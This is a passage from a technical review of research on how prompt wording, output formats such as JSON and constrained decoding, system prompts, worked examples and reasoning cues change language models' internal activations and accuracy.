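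Feldhus and colleagues argue that judgments from different tasks share a direction in the network's activations. Adding a direction computed from grammar ratings to Qwen2.5-7B raised its average expected rating on entailment from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma-3-12B, random directions of the same size lowered ratings instead. However, these tasks all asked for ratings, so the results don't show that the direction is shared across answer formats. A direction computed from yes-or-no prompts barely moved the similarity ratings of Qwen2.5-14B (2.94 to 3.01) and lowered those of Qwen2.5-7B. Transferring whole activation patterns from label prompts to rating prompts also rarely turned a low rating into a 4 or 5. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to competition among five digits, but a format-specific judgment would produce the same result.

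The explanation is least secure for Gemma-3-12B, the model that gave the boy and the lake a 3 and a "No". It is the main exception to the claim that the evaluator is a separate part. Removing its evaluator cut accuracy on clinical knowledge from 79% to 18%, while random removal cut it to 56%. Zeroing only the three shared attention heads lowered accuracy by 16 points, while zeroing three random heads didn't lower it. For helpfulness and sentiment, restoring 200 connections recovered almost none of the model's judgment. On the similarity task that included the boy and the lake, the transfer worked for only half of the pairs.

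Even a successful transfer may copy more than the judgment. In Gemma-3-12B, the shared components include early ones that encode the input, so the copied activations may also carry information about the new sentences. Later layers could then use that information to judge the sentences again.

Scores read directly from the network can match human ratings better than the scores it prints, which further supports selection. Feldhus and colleagues fitted a single direction in one attention head to the model's own ratings, without human labels. When Llama-3.1-8B rated similarity, scores read from this direction had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.71 for the printed digits. In both Qwen models, though, the printed digits did slightly better than the direction. The expected rating, which requires only the digits' probabilities, beat the printed digit in 14 of 15 comparisons.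 So some of the information that a format appears to destroy is still in the probabilities, and is lost only when software keeps just the most likely token.

### How much formatting moves scores

Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied features of a prompt's format that carry no meaning, such as spacing, capital letters and separators, and measured the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst format. According to *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), the difference reached 76 points, and neither larger models nor solved examples in the prompt eliminated the sensitivity to format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a difference of 45 points between prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9% with the worst one.

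These figures are extremes from models that are now old. The difference between best and worst can grow but never shrink as researchers try more formats, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical change. Later models can still show large effects, though. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) finds that changing only the separator between solved examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites work on system prompt formatting in which GPT-4 was less sensitive than GPT-3.5 but still affected.

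Part of the effect arises outside the model, when scoring software cannot find the answer in a reply. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compares 140,000 replies from four models on seven tasks, using five versions of the formatting instructions. Some models were much more sensitive to format than others, and much of the difference in accuracy correlated with whether software could parse the reply.

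Asking for a particular format now has little effect on some recent models. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for the answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Compared with free text, average scores rose by 1 to 3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but fell by 1 to 7 points for all six open models, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues consider their four commercial models too few for a general conclusion, and the three that improved all come from the cheaper end of their makers' ranges.

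### The dispute over JSON

JSON is a text format of named fields, such as {"answer": 166}, that software can read reliably. A developer can ask for it in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that restricting the output format harms reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in free text, 75% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. Nearly all its JSON replies could be parsed, so parsing failures do not explain the drop. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%, but the parser failed on 60% of its JSON replies, so most of its drop probably has nothing to do with reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON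 mode (the providers' setting for valid JSON) narrows the possible answers, and models using it often did as well as they did in free text, or better.

A rebuttal came from .txt, the company behind Outlines, a software library for constrained decoding. The company has an interest in the outcome, but several of its objections are easy to check. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt points out that one of the JSON prompts told the model only to "use the tool", without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields. He also compared three ways of scoring the same stored replies from Llama-3-8B on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The replies were 35% correct when scored with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used as a parser, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

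Kurt ran Llama-3-8B on Last Letter with better prompts, and it scored 73% without format enforcement and 77% with it, a difference of six questions out of 150. The original chart had shown less than 10% for JSON mode. Kurt's unenforced condition also asked for JSON, so the comparison isolates the effect of *enforcing* a format but does not show whether asking for one does harm.

An independent replication, Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), fixed this by giving the unenforced condition a plain-text format. It still found Llama-3-8B about equally good either way. But on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in free text and 90% with an enforced JSON schema, which specifies the fields. With three solved examples in the prompt, it scored 93% in free text and 66% with the schema. Better prompts therefore removed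 much of the original effect, but not all of it.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by keeping the prompt the same and switching constrained decoding on and off. In the open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcement lowered it by another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%, but raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92%. They found a significant loss in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to cause it. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) reports similarly small effects of enforcement in four models that process customers' orders, where the share of orders with the right meaning changed by between −1.7 and +4.3 points.

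*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that renaming the fields can change accuracy substantially even when the structure stays the same, for better or worse depending on the model and the task. Field names are part of the input, so they can work as instructions.

The latest large test, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), found that enforcing the answer format generally maintained or improved accuracy across several families of open models when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. But the most consistent gains, up to 17.4 points, came from rules about which answers were valid, such as requiring a Last Letter answer to have exactly four letters. These rules give the software information about the answer and let it block some wrong ones, which is a small case of system extension.

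A model could still score lower when it reasoned inside a JSON field than when it reasoned in free text. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% on Last Letter when it reasoned inside JSON, with large differences between prompts, and 90% when it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer under the same kind of rule. The older Qwen3-8B did better reasoning inside JSON, at 78% compared with 72%.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

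A format can also change how much the model works out before it answers. Suppose a developer wants two fields for the warehouse problem, the reasoning and the number of crates. Both of the following replies are valid JSON with the same fields:

```
{"reason": "8 × 26 = 208, 17 + 208 = 225, 225 − 59 = 166", "answer": 166}
{"answer": 225, "reason": "17 crates plus 8 × 26 makes 225"}
```

In the first reply, the network can use 208 and 225 when it produces the answer. In the second, it must produce the answer as soon as the field opens, using only the question and some punctuation. The reasoning that follows can't affect the number and may simply justify it. The replies may be about the same length, but the first has more useful tokens before the answer.

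Tam and colleagues found this reversal. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" before "reason", and JSON mode scored significantly worse than asking for JSON in the prompt. OpenAI's JSON mode also went through its function-calling interface, but the order is the most likely cause of the lower score. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a reasoning template likewise lost its benefit when the rest of the prompt forced the conclusion to come first. The argument assumes that the model writes from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) applies the same reversal to diffusion language models, whose output order need not match the order in which they reason.

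Removing the reasoning has a larger effect. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved about 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it reasoned in free text and 51% in JSON mode, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the interface forced it to reply with a function call, it filled in the arguments without reasoning and solved 10%. JSON syntax can't explain the drop, because JSON mode requires it too.

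Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that constrained decoding does no harm, and it is compatible with these losses. They fix the reasoning that precedes the answer and consider only the answer's tokens. If Z_t is the total probability of the tokens that the format allows at step t along the correct answer, then

P_constrained(correct) = P(correct) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

No Z_t exceeds 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall, provided that the format permits it.

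The proof leaves out correct answers that the model would reach only after writing something the format forbids. In the warehouse example, the model gave 225 a probability of 0.45 and 166, the correct answer, a probability of 0.25. Suppose the other 0.30 belongs to "The", the first word of a worked solution that reaches 166 nine times in ten. A rule that allows only digits removes "The" and raises the probability of 166 as an immediate answer to 0.25/0.70, or 36%, as the proof predicts. But without the rule the model would have reached 166 in 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.9, or 52%, of its attempts, because it could also have written out the solution. Lee and colleagues cite a related proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a format that permits only a finite set of outputs and no reasoning restricts the class of problems a model can solve.

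Most structured formats leave some room for reasoning but may shorten it. In the open models that Lee and colleagues tested, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the same model's free-text reply. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction, though this is only a correlation. About 24% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format, but that figure exaggerates the harm. At an average accuracy of 61.5%, it amounts to a loss of about 15 points, yet the average fell by only 4, so wrong answers that became right must have made up for roughly 11 points.

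In a better test, Lee and colleagues let models write hidden reasoning before the formatted reply, with the format request still in the prompt. The format then barely lowered performance on the reasoning tasks, compared with free text that also followed hidden reasoning. If merely having the request in the prompt had damaged the reasoning, the loss should have remained. Answering in free text first and converting the answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two.

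Enforcing a format alone can occasionally make a model skip the calculation. With XML enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points because the model filled the fields with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Enforcing JSON caused no such collapse, perhaps because the model's training had concentrated on JSON.

Formats can also improve the reasoning a model writes before its answer. On logic puzzles, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-text replies by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. When it replied in JSON with a reasoning field, it worked through the clues in order, and its score rose by 6 to 8 points. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) likewise attributes most of the gains it finds from JSON to the extra tokens the models generated.

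## System prompts, instructions and examples: what they alter inside the network

A user can ask a model for the capital of Egypt with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with examples that pair Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, followed by "Egypt". An operator can also put "You are a physics professor at MIT" before either prompt. If the model replies "Cairo" every time, the prompts may have engaged the same parts of the network or different ones.

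Outputs alone rarely show whether a prompt changed a model's reasoning or only its answers. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* gives three small models pairs of sentences and measures how much more often they answer "contradiction" when the prompt stresses contradiction than when it is neutral. An increase does not show whether the prompt changed how the network compared the sentences or only made that answer more likely.

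### How much of the network a system prompt changes

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the internal states of 17 instruction-tuned models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with and without a system prompt. They wrote 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and combined each with 100 general queries about facts, reasoning and creative writing.

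Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables of numbers from the same layer. Each table has a row for every token and a column for every number in a token's vector. Table X comes from the run with the system prompt, and table Y from the run without it. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The result is 1 when the tokens are similar to and different from each other in the same pattern in both runs, and 0 when the two patterns have nothing in common. If each vector held just one number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the runs. Three tokens with the values 1, 2, 3 in one run and 11, 12, 13 in the other would have a CKA of 1. If the second run gave 3, 0, 3 instead, the CKA would be 0.

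A prompt's *penetration depth* is the percentage of a model's layers in which CKA, averaged over the queries, falls below 0.95. The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of prompt | Example | Penetration depth (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% ± 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% ± 14.2 |
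| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% ± 24.5 |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% ± 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% ± 9.7 |

Persona prompts also penetrated much further than safety prompts in the largest models (81.5% against 9.1% in Llama-3.1-70B, and 33.0% against 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B). Length does not explain the gap, since the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8. Across all prompts, penetration also varied widely by model, from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

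The percentages depend on the threshold. OLMo-2-7B's figure falls to 54.5% at a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.95, and rises to 81.8% at 0.99, although the ranking of the models hardly changes. Usama and Chang justify 0.95 by comparing runs under identical prompts, where CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but their own figures give about 16. That is still far more than the variation between identical runs, so the changes they count are real.

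### A different style or different reasoning

Usama and Chang conclude that persona and format prompts deeply restructure a model's computation. CKA shows that the internal states differ, but much of the difference may reflect the style of the coming reply. A model answering the warehouse question as a Shakespearean actor has to produce archaic words in meter, so its states could differ in half the layers even if it computes 17 + 8 × 26 − 59 exactly as it would without the persona.

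The differences among the prompts fit this explanation. The Shakespearean actor prompt had a penetration depth of 61.2%, compared with 36.2% for the kindergarten teacher, and Usama and Chang suggest that the effect grows with the distance from a model's usual way of writing. The domain prompts also assign an identity, such as a lawyer or a chef, but don't specify a style, and their average penetration depth was only about half that of the persona prompts.

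CKA can also miss changes that matter, because subtracting the column averages removes anything a prompt adds equally to every token, as in the example with 11, 12, 13. A system prompt could therefore push all the vectors in one direction, change the answer, and still have a penetration depth of zero. Safety prompts do leave traces that CKA hardly detects. A simple classifier could identify the category of the system prompt from the internal states at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

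The figure for safety prompts may also be low because the queries were harmless, and an instruction to refuse dangerous requests changes little about how a model should answer a harmless question. One of the four prompts in the safety category says "You have no restrictions", yet its effect across the layers correlates at 0.997 with that of the other three. This correlation shows only that CKA rises and falls in the same layers, which can happen even when the changes inside those layers are quite different, so it doesn't establish Usama and Chang's conclusion that the opposite instructions use identical pathways.

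Usama and Chang used activation patching to test whether the altered layers affect behavior. They ran each model with a system prompt on ten coding queries, such as a request for a Python function that reverses a string. In the five most altered layers (lowest CKA), they replaced the activations with those from a run without the system prompt. They then did the same for the five least altered layers (highest CKA). They measured the share of output lines that contained indentation, brackets or programming keywords. A model passed if patching the most altered layers moved this share by at least 0.01 more than patching the least altered ones. Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest models, patching the most altered layers moved the share by more than 0.42, while patching the least altered ones moved it by less than 0.03.

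This is weak support for a change in reasoning, because the score measures how much of a reply looks like code, not whether the code works. One persona prompt includes the instruction "Only write code, no explanations." If a patch cancels that instruction, explanations return and the score falls, even if the function in the reply is the same. The comparison is also uneven, because swapping activations in layers where the two runs barely differ will change little, whatever those layers do. A fairer control would swap in equally large differences that are unrelated to the prompt.

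Usama and Chang also found that models with greater penetration gave more varied replies across the 20 prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.76. They measured variety by the overlap in wording, so a change in style could also explain this result. They did not test whether any system prompt made a model solve more problems. They took their CKA measurements before the model had written anything, so these would not capture whether a persona leads a model to work through a problem differently in its reply.

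### Instructions and worked examples

The capital-city prompts offer a cleaner comparison because both call for the same one-word reply. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared instructions with worked examples on 50 simple tasks of this kind. They used *function vectors*, a method that Todd and colleagues had introduced for examples, and extended it to instructions.

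Suppose the aim is to find the attention heads that carry the task "name the capital". The experimenter runs many prompts on which the model succeeds and records each head's average output at the last token. Next comes a spoiled prompt, in which the examples have the wrong capitals, so the task is no longer clear. The experimenter inserts one head's recorded average into this run and measures

effect of the head = P(Cairo, with the insertion) − P(Cairo, without it)

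A task's function vector is the sum of the recorded outputs of the 20 attention heads with the largest average effects across tasks. Adding the vector for naming capitals to the residual stream about a third of the way up the network can make a model name a capital when the prompt contains only "Egypt". To test instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction in the prompt with unrelated text of similar length and likelihood, or with an instruction for another task.

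Function vectors derived from instructions raised the best models' accuracy on prompts without an instruction from below 20% to above 50%. But the attention heads used to build them were mostly different from those identified using examples. The two sets of 20 heads had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. That is still more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's roughly one thousand heads would usually share one or none.

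Davidson and colleagues found another sign of common machinery beyond the shared heads when they built mixed vectors, using heads identified with one kind of prompt and outputs recorded under the other. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less with instruction heads and outputs from examples than with the opposite mix. With unrelated heads, it dropped to the baseline or below. The heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to play a minor part in handling examples too.

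Adding both function vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, as one would expect if they carried different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention.

The overlap might be small simply because the two searches restore different information. A prompt with shuffled capitals still shows that the answer should be a city, while unrelated text doesn't show that there is a question to answer. Some heads in the instruction set may supply that missing information instead of the task itself. Davidson and colleagues found broadly similar heads with all three kinds of replacement text, including instructions for other tasks, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They also acknowledge that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none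 exists.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for such a common representation in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They took seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, and posed each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a relation's function vectors from open questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple choice, which means they had almost nothing in common. This adds to the evidence from answer formats that part of a model's machinery is specific to the form of a task.

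Opiełka and colleagues then selected a second set of heads, whose outputs were similar for the same relation and different for different relations, regardless of the form. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a *concept vector*. The top 20 heads for each kind of vector had at most four in common. Concept vectors look alike across forms because the heads were chosen that way, so using the vectors to steer a model gives better evidence.

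The test used prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French. Given the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B favored the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. A function vector for opposites, taken from open-ended English questions, raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One taken from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of the opening bracket of an answer such as "(a)" by 53 points, and one taken from French questions produced the beginnings of French words. The concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever type of question they came from.

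So the network does contain something like the relation "opposite" that stays the same across forms, but it isn't the main driver of the answers. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one form into another, the function-vector heads still had the largest effects. Concept vectors did almost nothing unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. They may detect which task a prompt poses while other heads carry it out, or they may belong to a backup route that ordinary prompts hardly use. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

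### Recalling a fact or copying the prompt

Wording can also determine whether a model's answer comes from what it learned in training or from the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu and colleagues gave models a false statement and then repeated its opening words, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model continues with "Apple" if it recalls the fact and "Google" if it copies from the prompt.

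Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and then recast the second sentence as a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They kept only items that the model answered correctly without the false statement, so the model could recall the fact in every case.

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, gave the true answer for 304 of 6,098 items (5%) with the original wording and for 2,158 of 4,329 items (50%) with the question. The two sets of items differ because Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the questions separately and added new ones, so the selection may account for some of the difference in results. Replacing only the first word, "Redefine", had much less effect. The share of true answers was 1.9% with "Review" and 6.4% with "Assess".

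The internal measurements suggest why the question helps. Two attention heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small suppress the copied word. When Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of true answers rose from 5% to 46% with the original wording and from 50% to 94% with the question. But the 94% excludes more than 1,300 replies that were neither the true nor the false answer, so weakening the copying did not always produce the true answer. The question probably also weakens the copying, because it no longer repeats the start of the false sentence and so leaves less of a pattern to continue.

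Dotsinski and colleagues found a smaller effect in larger models. The question lowered the score of the predicted token by about 20% in GPT-2 small, and by less than 10% in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that larger models are better at extracting the meaning of a prompt and less prone to blind repetition. But percentage changes in a token's score are hard to compare between models, because adding the same amount to every score changes the percentage but not the probabilities. In Pythia, the modest drop was enough for the true answer to overtake the false one on average. The three models differ in age and training as well as size.

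The heads responsible were harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the head that most favored copying, or boosting the two that most favored the fact, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The work may be spread across more heads in this model, or reading token scores from intermediate layers may not suit it.

Some of the apparent recall may be copying. More than half of the items that Ortu and colleagues used for GPT-2 small were about cars or computers, and many of the product names contain the answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". The same two heads had much less influence in other subject areas. Their apparent role in determining whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt may therefore be limited to certain kinds of question.

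### Switching between mechanisms that already exist

An explicit instruction can control the same choice. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a statement such as "The capital of France is London" and asked for the capital of France. They instructed the model either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 reached 85 to 95% accuracy.

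Researchers reasoned that a model must be able to retrieve "Paris" from its training, find "London" in the prompt, and choose between the two. By patching (copying internal states) between runs with opposite instructions, they narrowed the choice down to certain layers. In one layer, they found a single direction along which changing a state's value switches the answer between "Paris" and "London". Because this is one direction among thousands, the change might barely lower CKA, a measure of similarity between sets of internal states, despite its effect on the answer.

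The search looks for a direction that switches the answer, so finding one doesn't prove that the network normally uses it. Two other results make it more plausible that the network does. The two instructions produced clearly different values along the direction in models that did well on the task, but overlapping values in models that did badly. The direction also worked in versions of the same models that hadn't been fine-tuned, on prompts with no instruction to follow or ignore the statement. Minder and colleagues therefore seem to have found a control that existed before they trained the models on the task.

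Davidson and colleagues have similar evidence for instructions. They took function vectors from models trained to follow instructions and added them to the corresponding *base models*, which had been trained only to continue text. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level the vectors achieved in the models they came from, but the two Llama-3.2 base models gained little or got slightly worse. The base models that improved could already do the tasks, and training them to follow instructions had mainly added a better way to get from an instruction to the task.

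A prompt cannot add a mechanism to a network whose weights are fixed, but it can change which existing mechanisms run or which has the most influence on the answer. If the network retrieves both "Apple" and "Google" and the wording determines which one it outputs, the prompt has only selected an answer. Instructions and examples change the process if they lead to "Cairo" through different heads, but only modestly, since both routes reach an answer the model could already give. The tasks in these comparisons of instructions, examples and copying all need only a fact or a simple change to a word, so they don't show whether a prompt can make a model use its existing mechanisms in sequence to solve a problem it cannot solve in a single pass.

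## Prompts and cues that start a model reasoning

When Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to questions, models wrote out worked solutions and often scored far higher, although the phrase contains no facts about a problem and no method for solving it. The phrase seems to trigger this way of answering. If the model already writes worked solutions some of the time, the phrase may be selecting that kind of response, even if writing out a solution then lets the model compute something new.

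### Starting the reasoning without the prompt

If the phrase acts as a switch for reasoning, an experimenter should also be able to start the reasoning by changing the model's internal state directly. He, Xiong and colleagues tried this in six models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, 2026). They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector from the residual stream as a much longer list of numbers, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes it easier to change one aspect of the model's state without disturbing the rest.

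He and colleagues took 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems, and posed each one in two ways. A direct prompt asked for the answer without explanation, and a reasoning prompt asked the model to think step by step. For each feature k, they computed

Δ_k = average activation under the reasoning prompt − average activation under the direct prompt

at the point where the model was about to write its first token. They turned up the features with the largest differences one at a time, under the direct prompt, and kept those that improved the answers. In the final test, they turned up the chosen features for the first token only. They used one feature in each Llama model, five in each Qwen model and ten in each Gemma model. The table gives accuracy on new GSM8K problems, with the average number of tokens per reply in brackets.

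| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

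Steering recovered at least 70% of the reasoning prompt's gain in every model. But the steered models wrote much longer replies than under the direct prompt, so steering replaced the reasoning prompt but not the written steps. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely first tokens were mostly numbers and symbols, such as a dollar sign, until steering made "Let" the most likely. Turning up the single feature even one token later had much less effect. The feature may therefore work mainly by changing how the reply begins. An experimenter could check this by writing "Let" at the start of the reply.

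A feature found this way might respond only to the style of a worked solution. To test this, He and colleagues wrote a control prompt that asked Llama-3.1-8B to restate the problem in steps, using words such as "First" and "Therefore", but not to do any calculations before answering. The feature was less active under this prompt than under the direct one. Prompts such as "Think carefully before answering", which don't mention steps, activated it strongly. So the feature isn't tied to step-by-step wording. But the control prompt also forbids reasoning, so the feature may track whether the prompt asks for reasoning rather than whether the model is doing any.

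Stronger activation of the feature did not bring more accurate answers. Some alternative prompts activated it more than the step-by-step prompt did, but accuracy was similar. Under the reasoning prompt, the average activation was 0.10 for correct answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, a difference easily explained by chance. He and colleagues conclude that the feature marks the start of a reasoning mode but is a poor indicator of how well the reasoning goes.

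Even the link to the reasoning mode is weak. The correlation between the feature's activation and the type of prompt was 0.14, so prompt type accounted for only about 2% of the variation. He and colleagues turned the feature up by 15 times its average size, and the features in Qwen3-4B by 70 times. Their experiment is good evidence that these features can start a worked solution, but weaker evidence that ordinary prompts usually start one this way.

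They also tried the reverse, suppressing 25 features in Qwen3-4B throughout its replies to the reasoning prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61% to 12%, while the replies grew from 421 to 479 tokens. If the features only switched reasoning on, suppressing them should have brought back short answers. The long, wrong solutions suggest that some of the features take part in the reasoning itself, or that the suppression did general damage. Suppressing 25 unrelated features would help tell these possibilities apart.

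On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reasoning prompt lowered every model's score. A length limit is a more likely cause than the one He and colleagues suggest, which is that the questions depend little on multi-step reasoning. Qwen3-4B's replies averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, which looks like a cutoff at 512, and it scored 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a further test, a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 3,500 tokens per question. Its score rose from 34.3% with the direct prompt to 42.9% with the reasoning prompt and 41.4% with steering.

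### Two tokens at the start of a reply

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first one or two tokens of a base model's reply and let the model write the rest, without changing its weights.

To find good openings, the researchers listed 20 that each model was likely to produce on 30 training problems. They sampled 16 solutions per problem after each opening, then chose the opening whose solutions agreed most often on the final answer, which requires no answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen opening was a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". The period completes the last sentence of the prompt. For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" and a comma.

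Beginning the reply with the "Okay" cue raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%, and Qwen3-14B's from 72% to 87%. One problem says that 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and asks how many students the school has. When the reply began with a line break and "Answer", Olmo-3-7B gave the wrong answer, 1002, in five tokens. When it began with "Okay", the model wrote 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251. Both models' prompts already included an instruction to work step by step, so the cue improved accuracy beyond what that instruction had achieved.

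Longer replies don't fully explain why the cue works. The cue raised average length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but ten randomly chosen openings also lengthened replies, and those replies scored only 27% to 47%. When Wang and colleagues graded only the first part of each reply, cued replies scored higher at every cutoff from 1,000 tokens up.

Olmo-3-7B's replies without a cue help explain the gain. The model began 29% of them with a period and a blank line, and 72% of those were correct. It began another 56% with a period and a single line break, of which 25% were correct. The remaining 15% began in other ways, and 46% of those were correct. Weighted by how often they occur, these figures give the overall score:

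0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 ≈ 41.5%

If the model always opened with the blank line and nothing else changed, its score should rise toward 72%. When Wang and colleagues forced that opening, without "Okay", the model scored 77%. The 72% estimate is rough, because the model may use the blank line more often on easier problems. But on the 340 problems where the model used the blank line in only some replies, those replies were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others. Most of the gain therefore comes from selection, meaning that the forced opening makes the model always write a kind of reply it already wrote more than a quarter of the time.

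Repeated sampling supports this. The cue raised Olmo-3-7B's chance of solving a MATH-500 problem in one try by 36 points, but raised its chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries only from 94.0% to 95.4%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder problems from an American school competition, Qwen3-14B's chance of at least one success in 16 tries rose more, from 38% to 62%. Sixteen tries are too few to show whether its cue made new answers possible or only selected answers the model could already produce. Without the cue, the model has only about a 4% probability of beginning a reply with it, so roughly half of all batches of 16 uncued replies would contain none that begins that way.

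The probability of a whole reply is the product of two factors:

P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest of the reply, given the opening)

A cue fixes the opening and leaves the second factor unchanged, so in this sense the switch is entirely selection. But different openings lead to very different amounts of computation. In the school example, the network ran five passes for one reply and 335 for the other, and in the longer reply it could use what it had already written. After a single line break, Olmo-3-7B often went straight to "Answer", and only 14% of those replies were correct. A cue can therefore select a reply in which the model does more computation, but separate tests on the written steps are needed to find out whether they make the answer right.

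### How a word becomes a cue

Wang and colleagues also asked why "Okay" has this effect. The Allen Institute publishes the training data for Olmo-3-7B, including the data for mid-training, a late stage that uses selected text. In the mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic worked solutions start with "Okay". To test whether this pattern causes the effect, Wang and colleagues edited the data and retrained the model from the same starting point.

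One edited version has "chicken" in place of every "okay". Another also has "Okay," in place of the label "Question:", which begins many short question-and-answer texts. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after training on 10 billion tokens of each version. Each opening word follows a period and a blank line.

| Opening of the reply | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
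|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

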